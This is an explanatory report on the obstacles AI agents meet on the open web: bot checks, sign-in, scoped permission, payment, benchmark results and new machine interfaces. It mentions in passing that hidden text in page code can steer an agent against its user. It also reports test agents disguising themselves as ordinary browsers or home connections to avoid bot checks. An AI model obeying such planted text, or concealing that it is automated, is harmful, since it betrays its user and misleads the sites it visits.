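# Why AI agents still struggle to act on the open web: interfaces, identity, permission, payment and the websites' consent

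## What an agent needs from a website, and where it gets stuck

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal set by a person by taking actions, such as clicking, calling online services or paying. As of December 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but on ordinary websites they still get stuck on ten-minute errands such as changing a booking, returning a parcel or buying boots.

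Two agents brought the problem to a mass market in autumn 2026. According to Rijo's *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (2026), Meta launched Muse on September 8, at first only in the United States, and the agent runs its own browser, fills in forms, books travel and completes checkout. Meta says that by October 21 more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up a Muse agent, and that about a quarter of them used it on any given day. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, for its more expensive plans in September and on December 2 opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month.

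Three parties are involved when such an agent acts on the web. The user is the person the agent acts for. The operator is the company that runs the agent as a service (Meta for Muse, OpenAI for Dots). The site is the website or online service where the agent tries to act, together with the business behind it. *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), a position paper from Cloudflare, relies on the same division. Cloudflare's network handles traffic for more than 20% of the web. The company sells sites tools to admit or block automated visitors, so it has a commercial interest in how people describe the problem.

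*The Internet Was Built For Human Agency* (Komaitis and Chowdhury, 2026) compares an AI agent to an insurance broker or an estate agent, an intermediary who works from incomplete information and may unintentionally serve the client badly. The paper calls it naive to treat the agent as just another user.

Where the agent runs also matters. Muse and Dots are hosted agents, which run on their operators' computers, so their requests reach the site from a data centre. Other agents, such as OpenClaw, run on the user's own device, sometimes inside the user's browser. These agents can inherit the user's internet address, saved sign-ins and history with a shop, which a hosted agent starts without.

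### One errand, step by step

Suppose a user writes to an agent: return the jacket I bought last month, and buy a warmer one for $60.

The agent has to find the right shops. For the return, it can get the shop's name from the order confirmation in the user's mailbox, if the user has given it access. For the new jacket, it must search, but shops present themselves to people, through landing pages, recommendations and a keyword box. *Building an open Agentic Internet* (Galilee, Papper and Galloni) describes this box as made for a human who types slowly and skims. An agent can use it, but it is a clumsy tool for software that could compare every jacket in the catalogue at once.

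The shop designed its pages for people, who can take in a photograph, a size chart and a crossed-out price together. A browser agent, meaning one that uses these same pages, has to recover all this from the page's code or a screenshot. Galilee and colleagues, who write for Cloudflare, describe how an agent adds an item to a to-do list. It parses the code, guesses which button means "Add", simulates a click and depends on the page not having changed since it last looked. A return form with a drop-down list of reasons and a choice of couriers gives the agent more chances to guess wrong.

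Software usually deals with other software through an API (application programming interface), a documented set of functions that a program can call directly. If the shop offered one for returns, the agent would send the order number and the reason for the return, and the shop's server would send back a return label. A shop may well have an API for its own phone app and its couriers, but none that an outsider's agent is allowed to call. Even where one exists, the agent has to know its format. A protocol addresses this with published rules that let independently built systems work together, as the web's own protocol lets any browser fetch a page from any server. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, gives services a common format for describing tools that a model can call.

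Before any of this, the agent may have met the shop's anti-bot system, software that tries to identify automated visitors and block or challenge them. The best-known challenge is the CAPTCHA, a small test, such as picking out the pictures with traffic lights, that people pass easily and software is supposed to fail. Most checks are less visible. In an April post, Cloudflare (2026) described "human detection" as a search for the patterns people leave when they use a keyboard, a screen, a browser and a device. Gradient, an investor in companies that build browser agents, has listed the assumptions behind individual checks: that visitors click at human speed (limits on the rate of requests), that each device has one user (device fingerprints), and that a visitor stays in one place (reputation scores for internet addresses). Newer systems such as Cloudflare's Precursor follow a visitor's behaviour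 through the whole session, while older tools relied on one checkbox, according to The Next Web's *The web is now mostly bots*.

A hosted agent can fail several of these checks at once because it works at machine speed, from a data centre, at an address that many users may share. *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* (Parvez, 2026) reports that in the autumn of 2026 some sites turned agents away for security reasons, some mistook them for scrapers (programs that copy pages in bulk), and some blocked them deliberately.

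An agent could identify its operator in the line of text that every browser sends with its name, but any program can copy that line. A public-key signature is harder to fake. The operator signs each request with a secret key, and the site checks the signature with a matching public key, which can't be used to forge one. Lee's *The age of agents* presents such signatures as a way to recognise agents now that private individuals, and not only a bot's owner, direct what it does. A valid signature would show the shop that the request came from Meta's machines, but not whether the person behind it had ever bought a jacket there.

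To do that, the agent has to sign in. When a customer enters a password, the shop's server gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with every later request so that the server can recognise the visitor. The activity linked by that cookie is called a session. Sites also usually use cookies to remember that a visitor has passed a CAPTCHA, according to PC Gamer's *Increasingly the distinction between bots and humans is moot*. An agent in the user's own browser may find the sign-in cookie already there. A hosted agent starts without it and needs the password, and perhaps the code that the shop sends to the user's phone. The shop's designers assumed that whoever has both is the customer. Some sites also check for "impossible travel", when one account signs in from two places too far apart to travel between in the time available. If a user signs in at home in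 Ohio and their agent signs in from Oregon ten minutes later, this check can't distinguish the agent from someone using a stolen password.

Once signed in, the agent can typically do whatever the user can do, including reading old orders, changing the delivery address and spending a gift balance. Shops had little reason to build narrower access, because they expected the person who signed in to be acting on their own authority. The user in this case authorized only one return and one purchase for $60. Even that permission leaves questions open, such as whether the $60 includes postage, whether the agent may accept store credit for the old jacket, and whether it should wait for the refund before buying. The shop has nowhere to record the user's answers and no way to enforce them, so the limits exist only in the agent's instructions.

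Payment raises the same difficulty. Card forms are designed for the cardholder to fill in, and the bank may then ask for a confirmation that only a person with the right phone can give. *Beyond the Sum* (Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino, 2025) describes an imaginary founder, Sam, who sets up a small software business. To register a domain, rent servers and take payments, Sam has to create accounts through web forms, confirm a code by phone and enter card details. Even services that offer an API require Sam to sign up by hand first. A user can get an agent past the card form by handing over the card number, but the number itself does not limit the agent to spending $60.

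After a purchase, someone has to keep proof of what the user asked for. An order page and an emailed receipt were enough when the buyer had seen the price and pressed the button. If an agent placed the order and the user later says "I never asked for a green one", the shop can show what it received and what it charged, but the agent's operator holds the user's instruction. In a paper, Cloudflare lists 14 problems that agents create and argues that sites bear the cost of nearly all of them, including disputed purchases, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*.

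The last step is undoing a mistake, such as sending back the wrong jacket or ordering the new one twice. Cancellation buttons and helplines suit a customer who notices an error and complains once. Cloudflare describes agents as tireless, running around the clock and acting in parallel, so one misread form can lead to many wrong orders before anybody checks. The paper's general rule is that the relationship between user and site, and each party's security duties, should still hold when an intermediary is involved. That settles who should be answerable in principle, but leaves open who pays the return postage.

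### How much of the traffic comes from agents

Automated visitors already outnumber people on much of the web, but few of them are agents running errands. At a press briefing on August 27, 2026, Cloudflare said that bots made about 60% of the requests for HTML, the code of web pages, that passed through its network, and that traffic from AI agents had grown by about 1,700% in a year, according to DeveloperZine's Japanese report on the briefing, *AIエージェント向けのWebと実行環境は、人間向けと何が違うのか*. A month later, Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) again put the automated share above half and called agents the fastest-growing part of automated traffic. The November position paper predicted that agents might soon overtake human browsing, but did not say when or give their present share.

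Agents carrying out tasks in a browser made up only about 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in 2025, and crawlers and scrapers made up nearly all the rest. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* gives this finding from HUMAN Security, a company that protects sites against bots. Many crawlers collect training data for AI models. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, reports that this was the purpose of 52% of requests in June 2026 among the crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare could identify.

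The most direct estimate of agents' share of visitors is also the smallest. Packer (2026), in *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)*, measured 9.8 million visitors over 30 days ending in late November and classed 0.2% of them as agents, or about 1 in 300 excluding bots. Bots made up 44% of visitors, lower than Cloudflare's 60% partly because Packer counted only visitors whose browsers run JavaScript, the programming language of interactive pages, while Cloudflare also counts simple programs that fetch a page and leave. Packer's detection service was two months old and had a few dozen customers, many of whom presumably signed up because they had trouble with bots. The estimate is therefore rough, but the true share would have to be five times higher for agents to reach 1% of visitors.

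Agent traffic is growing fast by every measure, but estimates of the rate differ. On the sites that HUMAN Security protects, it grew 2.6-fold from September to October, to about eight times the August figure, and Muse alone sent 59% of October's requests, as Rijo reports. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that DataDome, a competitor, found a rise of 41.5% for the third quarter. Timing may explain much of the difference, because the quarter ended three weeks after Muse's launch and DataDome detected Muse only in the last nine days of the quarter. Fortune (2026) pointed out in July that detection tools register only traffic that identifies itself as automated or matches a known signature, so all such counts treat an agent that passes for a person as human.

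HUMAN Security found that 85% of agents' requests in October went to product and search pages and 1.9% went to checkouts, although checkout requests roughly doubled within the month. Packer cites data from Microsoft Clarity, a web analytics service, which reported that 25% of agent sessions reached a checkout and 20% submitted a form in the period ending September 9. The two results are compatible because a session consists of many requests, and an agent may open forty product pages on the way to one checkout. Neither company's figure measures how many of those agents completed a purchase.

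### What the lag is

The lag is the gap between what a model can do in a test environment and what it can complete on live sites. On a copy of the shop, with a test account and no anti-bot system, the model finds the order, requests the return and buys the warmer jacket, but it does not finish the same task on the real site. Tasks that the model also fails on the copy are not part of the lag, because those failures come from the model's own limits. An agent has completed a task if the user only approves the final price, having asked to do so, but not if the user has to take over to solve a CAPTCHA.

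Traffic counts cannot measure this kind of gap, because an agent that an anti-bot system blocked before the page loaded would probably not appear in Packer's figures.

Nor did the gap come as a surprise. Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino named identity and authorization, the discovery of services, interfaces and payment as the four obstacles some twenty months before Muse appeared. People who work on the problem differ over why the remedies took longer than the models, and over which remedy matters most. Seven views are in play:

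1. Agents can use the web as it is, and a model that reads and clicks well enough needs no special arrangements from sites.
2. Sites should offer interfaces for machines, so that an agent can call a function for starting a return and need not hunt for the button.
3. Agents need an identity that sites can check, because a shop that cannot tell Muse from a scraper has reason to treat it as one.
4. Users need a way to give an agent limited permission, enough for one return and one purchase but not for the whole account.
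5. Payment and liability are the missing pieces, since shops and banks will hold back until they know who bears the loss on a disputed order.
6. Many sites have good business reasons to refuse agents, above all where they earn money from a person's attention.
7. Agents are not yet safe enough to admit, because text on a page can trick them into acting against their own users.

These views can be combined. Cloudflare, for example, campaigns for agent identities that sites can check, and it also lets customers block some agents only on pages with ads.

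## The view that agents can use the web as it is

Companies that build browser agents argue that a good enough model can use the interface a shop already has for its customers, and needs nothing else from the shop. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* (October 2024), which introduced screen control for the company's Claude models, presents this as a change from developers building special tools to suit the model: "Now, we can make the model fit the tools." Three months later, OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) described screen, mouse and keyboard as a "universal interface" that would let agents do the many less common tasks for which nobody has built an agent-friendly API. Google DeepMind's *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* (2025) notes that models can use some software through APIs, but that many tasks, such as filling in and submitting forms, still happen on pages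 made for people.

The first argument for this view is that many tasks can be done on a website but not through an API. A small shop with one part-time web developer may never build an API for returns, but it has a returns page. An agent that has learned how forms generally work can try that page without having seen it before. Anthropic had some evidence that this skill transfers. It trained Claude on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, without internet access, and the model then operated software it had not practised on.

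A browser agent also doesn't have to wait for websites to build an interface for it. OpenAI's Operator could act on the web "without requiring custom API integrations", according to *Introducing Operator* (2025). A machine interface helps only at the shops that have built one, whereas a better model improves the agent's chances at every shop as soon as it is released. The ability to operate a browser has also become a standard feature. Google launched it in October 2025 as a separate, specialised model and now offers it in the general-purpose Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to its current developer documentation, *Computer use*.

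### How a browser agent works

A browser agent works in a loop, as Google DeepMind's post describes. Suppose the agent has reached the order page for the jacket its user wants to return. The agent's software captures the page and sends it to the model with the user's request and a list of recent actions. The model chooses an action, such as clicking on "Return item", and an ordinary program carries out the click in the browser. The software then captures the page again, and the model checks whether the click worked. If a size chart opened instead of a return form, the model can close the chart and try another button. The loop runs until the task is complete, an error occurs, or the user or a safety rule stops it. The model must request the user's confirmation before some actions, including purchases.

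Some agents now take several actions before looking at the page again. In one set of tests from June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 482 tool calls per task in 103 turns. This saves time, but if a pop-up appears after the second of five clicks, the agent makes the other three without seeing it.

An agent can capture a page in three forms. One is a screenshot, which shows the page as a person would see it. Screenshots work for anything a screen can show, including a seat map or a photograph of a jacket, but to click "the blue button" the model has to work out its position on the screen. Anthropic's first version did this by counting pixels from the edges, and the company called training the model to count accurately "critical". Models have since become much better at locating items. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding a given item on a crowded screen, GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7%, against 76.9%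 for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's September 2026 launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*. A remaining weakness is that screenshots are still images, so the model could miss a notification that appears and vanishes between two of them, as Anthropic warned.

The agent can also read the page's code, including the HTML that the server sends and the DOM (document object model), the browser's live record of every element on the page. The code gives the agent exact text and lets it act on a particular field without working out where that field sits on the screen. But the code of a shop page can be very long, with much of it devoted to layout and tracking, and the agent can't tell from it what a photograph shows. Attackers can also hide instructions for the agent in text within the code that no person would see.

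The third form is the accessibility tree, an outline of the page that browsers produce for screen readers, the programs that read pages aloud to blind people. It lists the role, name and state of each element, for example "button, Return item, unavailable". It is far shorter than the full code but contains most of what an agent needs to fill in a form. Its quality depends on the site's developers. If they made a button out of an unlabelled picture, the tree will have no useful name for it. Developers can supply names with ARIA labels, which are code written for assistive software, but a wrong label will mislead agents and blind customers alike. Drawing on research that the web firm Merj began in November 2025, Zecchini (2026) argues in *How AI Agents Use Websites, Where They Fail, and What to Fix* that accessible, standards-based pages help agents as a side effect. Zecchini also warns that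 each observation holds only for the model version tested, since a task that failed in December may now succeed and a new model may fail in a new way.

Many agents combine these inputs, and developers can choose between them. Anthropic's documentation page *Computer use tool* recommends a separate browser tool for tasks that stay within web pages, because that tool reads and acts on the page itself and doesn't need a full desktop. Webscale's August newsletter, *Issue two* (2026), explains that the browser tool acts on a named field or button, whereas the older method aimed at a position on the screen.

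### Results on copies of websites

Researchers test browser agents either on copies of websites or on live ones. A copy starts in the same state every time, and an agent can place an order there without making a real purchase. Live sites have real layouts, pop-ups and bot checks, but they change from week to week, which makes results hard to repeat.

WebArena, an early and influential test, uses self-hosted copies of a shop, a forum and similar sites. In January 2025, OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent completed 58.1% of WebArena's tasks, compared with 78.2% for people. It scored 87% on WebVoyager, which runs on live sites such as Amazon and Google Maps. OpenAI said most WebVoyager tasks are relatively simple, so the higher score does not show that live sites are easier to use than copies.

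Agents have improved quickly on OSWorld, which tests use of the whole computer with 369 tasks across Ubuntu, Windows and macOS (*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, 2026). Claude scored 14.9% in October 2024 and OpenAI's model scored 38.1% three months later, while people scored 72.4%. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 85.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected edition, according to a table R&D World (2026) compiled from the developers' own figures. The human score comes from the original edition, so the comparison is not exact, but models went from about a fifth of the human score to above it in twenty months.

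The typical OSWorld task takes a person about two minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by the research group XLANG Lab and collaborators, replaced these tasks with 108 longer ones, which take a person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim by following a guide, collecting receipts from an email account, matching them to bank records and finding an employee number in an old report. It also has to respond to an email that arrives midway and changes the task. The group built its own versions of 31 web services for these tests. Two people completed every task to confirm it was possible.

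The test has two scoring methods, and the difference matters to users. Each task receives a score between 0 and 1, based on about 27 checkpoints. *RSIAgent* (2026), which used the same test, defines the partial score as the average task score and the binary score as the share of tasks that score a full 1, each multiplied by 100. An agent that fills in nine tenths of every return form but never presses "Submit" could have a partial score of 90 and a binary score of 0. The best agent in the June paper, Claude Opus 4.8, had a partial score of 54.8% but finished only 20.6% of the tasks.

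Newer models have raised the partial score. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra at roughly 40 minutes per task, and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol at 75 minutes. These figures cover the 82 tasks that work without internet access, so they can't be compared directly with the June results. Tabbit's summary of Anthropic's release lists 77.9% for Claude Fable 5.1, but OpenAI notes that Anthropic had modified some of the tasks and the grading. All three are partial scores, so they don't show what share of tasks the agent finished.

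### Results on live websites

Agents also do well in tests on live websites. Google DeepMind reported in October 2025 that its model completed more than 70% of the 300 live-site tasks in Online-Mind2Web, with a delay of about 225 seconds. Browser Use's *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench*, from June 2026, reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 80%, 12 points above GPT-5.5, on live tasks that included searching, filling in forms and handling downloaded files. Browser Use makes software for browser agents and designed the test itself. The run cost $580.87 for 100 tasks, or nearly $6 each, which is expensive for a small errand such as returning a jacket.

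Agents' scores on live sites depend heavily on which tasks the testers keep. *Back to Basics* (2026), an October paper on a method for building web agents, describes its changes to the tasks in unusual detail. Its team moved the dates of 64 travel tasks forward by three years, because agents can't book hotels for past dates such as December 2023. The team also dropped 107 of WebVoyager's 643 tasks, some because they were out of date and others because no agent could complete them from the team's network. The same version of the agent scored 60.3% on the full set and 69.2% on the reduced one.

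The team removed 20 tasks on nine sites from Online-Mind2Web because the sites' bot checks stopped the agent. The agent presented itself as desktop Chrome rather than as an agent, and did not expose the browser setting that reveals when software is in control. However, the team did not let it solve CAPTCHAs or otherwise get past a check. Removing the tasks raised the score on this test only slightly, from 25.7% to 26.1%.

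*OSWorld 2.0* deliberately avoids the problem. It hosts its own websites, partly to escape the "anti-bot blocks" of live ones, and sends all web traffic through a residential proxy, a relay that makes requests appear to come from a home internet connection. These choices are reasonable for measuring a model's skill, but the resulting scores show only how well an agent performs once it has access to a site, not whether it would get that access on the open web.

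### Reliability over many steps

A user needs the agent to complete the errand at hand, and an average score can hide how uncertain that is. OpenAI's 2025 post lists some repeated trials on live sites. The agent built a shopping list in the task manager Todoist in ten out of ten attempts, but found a suitable house on the property site Redfin in only three out of ten. It found a concert hall in London in eight out of ten attempts when the request specified the hours and mentioned the site's filters, and in three out of ten when the request left these details out.

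*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of unevenness in 18 models, using questions that are easy for people. Its 544 questions, grouped in families of four close variants, include counting the coffee mugs with no steam rising from them and naming the colours of certain letters in a neon sign. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and variants, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. All five scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough, so they were able to answer the questions but did not do so consistently. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the most reliable model, at 92.4%.

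Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with images than with text. That matters for an agent that works from screenshots and has to tell a green jacket from a grey one. The exam probably overstates how often models fail at simple things, because each family was built around a question that at least one model had already got wrong. It also tests single answers, whereas an agent on a website has to get a series of steps right.

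Small error rates add up over such a series. Suppose an errand takes 30 steps, the agent gets each step right 98% of the time, and any mistake ruins the errand. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. At 99.5% per step, it rises to about 86%. Much longer tasks require even higher accuracy per step. When Claude Opus 4.7 took one action at a time on OSWorld 2.0, it averaged 318 actions per task and finished 13.9% of the tasks. On the same assumptions, that corresponds to a success rate of 99.4% per action.

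Builders of browser agents reply that steps are not independent, because an agent can notice a mistake and repair it. Anthropic saw Claude correct itself and retry when it met obstacles, even in the first version. Without repairs, an agent that gets 98% of steps right has a 55% chance of completing 30 steps. If it repairs half of its mistakes, its effective error rate falls to 1% per step and its chance rises to 74%. If it repairs three quarters of them, the chance is 86%, the same as for an agent that gets 99.5% of steps right and repairs nothing.

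The reply is correct in principle, but the models in the June paper devoted less than 7% of their activity to recovering from errors and fixing them. Many of their mistakes were also hard to notice. They clicked accurately enough, but they forgot a condition the user had set, missed a message that arrived midway, or guessed when they should have asked the user. A misplaced click usually produces a visibly wrong page, but a shop will accept an order for the wrong size, and every later step will appear to go well. Dependence between steps then works against the agent, because one false belief can spoil everything that follows.

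Completion rates in that paper fell as tasks got longer, as the arithmetic predicts. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 finished 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. None of the models shown finished any task that takes a person more than 163 minutes. Longer tasks may also be harder in other ways, so accumulated errors may not explain the whole decline. The June paper found that models were weak at keeping a user's original conditions in mind and at asking when a detail matters. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is better at both than earlier models.

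An ordinary errand is much shorter than most of these tasks. Returning a jacket falls between the two-minute tasks of the first OSWorld, where the best models now beat the human score, and the long office work of the second. Errands also have a natural checkpoint, because agents generally ask the user to approve an order before placing it. The claim that models can handle pages made for people looks largely right for errands of this size, and it becomes more accurate with each new generation of models.

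### Skill and the right to enter

The main objection to this view is that an agent able to use a page may not be allowed to open it. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) reports a test of 555 merchants' sites on September 30, 2026. The researchers sent each site a few harmless requests from two programs that openly identified themselves, a simple page fetcher and an automated browser. Of these sites, 119 (21%) challenged or refused at least one of the programs. The programs had requested little more than the home page, so a better model would have had no chance to use its skill.

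Even companies that presumably want visitors turn agents away. In a June 2026 study by David Kaufman, founder of the company Siteline, a simulated Claude agent looked up the prices of 100 leading business software products. It hit access errors in nearly a third of its runs, and in many of those had to take the prices from third-party blogs, according to PPC Land. Some sites may block agents by accident. Twelve of the 555 merchants had published llms.txt, a file meant to guide AI systems around a site, but blocked both of the researchers' programs from the home page.

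OpenAI's Operator asked its user to take over for sign-ins, payment details and CAPTCHAs, which limited what the agent could finish alone. Its universal interface did not technically require the sites' cooperation, but OpenAI worked with DoorDash, Instacart, OpenTable, Uber and other companies from the start.

Companies that build agents argue that an agent is a tool of the person using it rather than a separate visitor, much like the screen readers, password managers and ad blockers that people use without asking each site for permission. Galilee and colleagues point out that browsers have always identified themselves in a line called "User-Agent" because they act on a person's behalf. They argue that an AI agent likewise has a paying human behind it, so if you "block it", "you block your customer." *Meta Published 2 Documents About Muse And Only One Mentions Attacks* (Manic, 2026) reports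 that Meta's engineering post similarly treats its Muse agent's browsing as the user's own activity. In August 2026, a US appeals court accepted a version of this argument for Comet, the browser agent of the AI company Perplexity. Amazon, which wants to keep Comet off its site, has asked for a rehearing.

The comparison with a screen reader works best for an agent that runs in the user's own browser, where the only difference is that the agent controls the browser instead of the user. With hosted agents such as Muse and Dots, one company's software acts for many people at once. When a thousand such sessions reach a shop in an hour, each may well represent a different customer, but the shop has to rely on the operator to confirm this.

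## The view that sites should offer interfaces for machines

Even when an agent manages to use a page made for people, doing so may be slow and expensive. *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (Lù, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers have spent too much effort fitting agents to existing websites and should help design an interface for agents.

Supporters of machine interfaces first argue that agents waste text tokens on ordinary web pages. These tokens are the short chunks of text that models process, and developers pay for each one. The code of a single page can exceed a million text tokens. At GPT-4.1's price of $2 per million, an agent that read that much at each of 20 steps would cost about $40 per task. This is an extreme case, since most agents shorten the code or use the accessibility tree. Screenshots are cheaper, but they leave out hidden content, such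 as the options in a closed drop-down menu.

Agents also struggle when pages change. A shop can rewrite its site in a newer programming framework without altering how it looks, and an agent that reads the code then faces an unfamiliar page. A redesign that keeps the underlying code causes the same problem for an agent that works from screenshots.

Automated browsing also burdens sites. Lù and colleagues warn that automated browsers loading page after page can slow a site down for its human visitors. Galilee and colleagues report that much of the traffic from well-behaved bots on Cloudflare's network, amounting to billions of requests, is for pages that have not changed since the last visit.

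An ordinary API is only a partial solution because it usually offers far fewer actions than the page does. A shop's API, for example, may have no function for sorting products. Developers also limit how often a program may call it. If an agent calls a site's internal API with a key that grants broad access, it may skip safeguards such as the password prompt. Lù and colleagues propose a third kind of interface, which would allow more actions than the API but fewer than the page. It would send small versions of images, and agents would queue when the site was busy. The paper deliberately includes no prototype because they think site developers and users should help researchers design the interface.

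In *Towards an Agent-First Web*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) go further and propose a new markup language for agents. During a transition, sites would publish it alongside their pages for people.

### What each interface does

Developers have so far built interfaces for different parts of an errand. The simplest are for reading. A site can offer its pages in Markdown, a plain text format that marks headings and links with a few punctuation characters. The agent sends a request that lists Markdown as an accepted format, and the server returns that version instead of the HTML. Jesus and Morrison, who work at Cloudflare, report in *Introducing the Agent Readiness score. Is your site agent-ready?* that this cut the number of text tokens by up to 80%. A related proposal, llms.txt, dates from September 2024 and is a file that describes a site and lists its most important pages. It remains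 an informal convention, and Cloudflare's test of agent readiness skips it by default.

Markdown is little help to an agent that has to operate the site. In *Web$hell*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that plain-text versions of pages often omit buttons and input fields. Agents that read only this text did worse than browser agents at tasks like reordering a product, even when they had the same browser actions.

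NLWeb, an open-source project Microsoft introduced in 2025, lets websites answer questions in ordinary language. A shop that supports it can take a request such as "warm jackets under $60", search its own catalogue and return the matches as structured data. The data follows schema.org, a shared vocabulary in which a field such as "price" has the same meaning at every shop. *Agentic Web* (2025) argues that this makes agents less dependent on scraping, which breaks easily. Each NLWeb address also works as an MCP server, so an agent that already supports MCP can use it.

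OpenAPI, now at version 3.2, is the older format for calling functions. An OpenAPI file documents an API by listing each function's address, the data it needs and the data it returns. A developer reads the file and writes code to connect to that particular API. MCP, which Anthropic released in November 2024, lets an agent discover and use functions while it is working. The agent connects to a company's MCP server, receives the name, plain-language description and inputs of each available tool, and then calls the one it chooses. The server often just passes the call to the company's existing API.

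MCP standardises the form of a call but lets each company decide its content. In an example from Lù and colleagues, a tool that fetches a file requires an owner and a repository on GitHub, a service that hosts code, but a project number on its competitor GitLab. An MCP server may not have a machine interface behind it. The Playwright server that *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) used in its tests offers 21 tools, including ones for clicking and filling in forms, which operate ordinary pages through a browser.

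MCP's specification uses dates instead of version numbers. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) gives November 25, 2025 as the latest, and *Localizing Post-Wire Semantic Changes in MCP Agent Frameworks* (2026) still cited that version in September 2026. The second paper also lists a new MCP roadmap and a bug report, both from August. According to the bug report, Microsoft's agent software returned a tool's output twice if the server had sent it in two forms.

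WebMCP puts the tools inside a web page that is open in a browser, where they use the session that already exists. An agent can use an ordinary MCP server without opening a browser, but for anything private it has to show the server that it may act for the user. Engineers at Google and Microsoft proposed WebMCP in a community group of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web's main standards body, and Google offered an early preview in Chrome in February 2026. Community-group drafts are not W3C standards.

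Agent2Agent (A2A) lets an agent hand a task to another agent, which works out the steps, reports progress and can ask questions. When an agent calls a tool, it still decides every step itself. A shop's agent might accept the jacket return but reply that the refund will be smaller without the original tags. Google donated A2A to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. Version 1.0 came out in April 2026, and more than 150 organisations support it, according to Dey and Viradecha, who say it is mainly used for communication between companies' agents. Checkout has separate protocols.

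### One WebMCP tool, from registration to result

Galilee and colleagues give the complete code of a small WebMCP tool that adds an item to a to-do list. When the page loads, its script registers the tool with the browser, providing a name ("add-todo"), a one-line description for the model, the input the tool takes (a piece of text) and a function for the browser to run.

Suppose the user asks the agent to add "return the jacket" to the list. The agent receives the tool's name, description and input format. The model matches the request to the description and replies with a short structured message that names the tool and supplies the text. The browser then runs the function, which calls the site's own code to add the item to the user's list. The tool returns `Added: "return the jacket"`, and the agent can tell the user that the item has been added.

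This single call replaces the browser agent's steps of capturing the page, finding the text box and the "Add" button, and checking the result. A shop could register a similar tool for returns and list the accepted reasons in the input format, so the agent would not have to open a menu and guess.

However, the browser still has to load the page, so anti-bot systems remain an obstacle, and a hosted agent also has to sign in. The model can still pick the wrong order number. The agent also depends on the tool's report, and a faulty tool could return "Added" when it had added nothing.

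### Experiments that compare interfaces

An early comparison by Song and colleagues, *Beyond Browsing* (2025), used WebArena's copies of websites. According to *Building the Web for Agents* (2025), it compared agents that only browsed, agents that only called APIs, and hybrids that could do both. The hybrids beat browsing alone by more than 24%, according to *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (2026). Models were much worse at operating pages then, so the size of that gain is weak evidence about current models.

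The most direct test for shopping is *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (Steiner, Peeters and Bizer, 2025), from the University of Mannheim. The researchers built four simulated electronics shops with 4,421 product offers and gave agents 91 tasks, such as finding the cheapest offer for a product or completing an order. They ran each task with GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4. One agent used the shops' ordinary pages through the accessibility tree, without screenshots. A second used MCP, and a third used NLWeb. The fourth used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which here meant searching an index of previously crawled pages, and called special functions to place orders.

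| Interface | Tasks completed | Text tokens per task | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pages (HTML) | 57% | 241,000 | $0.52 | 291 seconds |
| Index of copied pages (RAG) | 68% | 47,000 | $0.10 | 50 seconds |
| MCP | 62% | 140,000 | $0.27 | 62 seconds |
| NLWeb | 64% | 71,000 | $0.10 | 53 seconds |

These figures are averages over the four models. A search task counted as completed only if the agent returned exactly the right set of products. MCP and NLWeb raised the completion rate by only five to seven percentage points but cut the time by about four fifths. NLWeb used about half as many text tokens as MCP for nearly the same completion rate. A shared vocabulary may explain part of this difference, because under MCP each shop had its own function names and data format. The models handled these variations but used more text to do so.

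The experiment probably overstates how much the interface itself improved accuracy. The MCP and NLWeb servers matched products by meaning, while the agent on the ordinary pages had the shops' free-text search box. A shop could improve that search box without offering a machine interface.

The advantage was also small where the agent had to act. On the cart and checkout tasks, the four models completed an average of 77% through ordinary pages and 82% through MCP. GPT-4.1 completed all of them on the pages but only 73% through MCP, while GPT-5 completed 67% on the pages and 93% through MCP. When GPT-5 had to find the cheapest product, it completed 75% of tasks on ordinary pages, slightly more than through any other interface, but took 465 seconds per task. Through MCP it completed 69% and took 76 seconds per task.

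Later work suggests that the gap in success between screens and APIs is shrinking. In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) gave the same models the same operations through a screen and through a text API. They tested four kinds of task, including finding a way through a building and marking objects in a video. The two scores were within four points on every kind, and the screen's score was higher on two. They expect that capable agents will eventually succeed equally often with either, although one may remain more efficient. None of the tasks involved a website, so the result is only indirect evidence about online shops.

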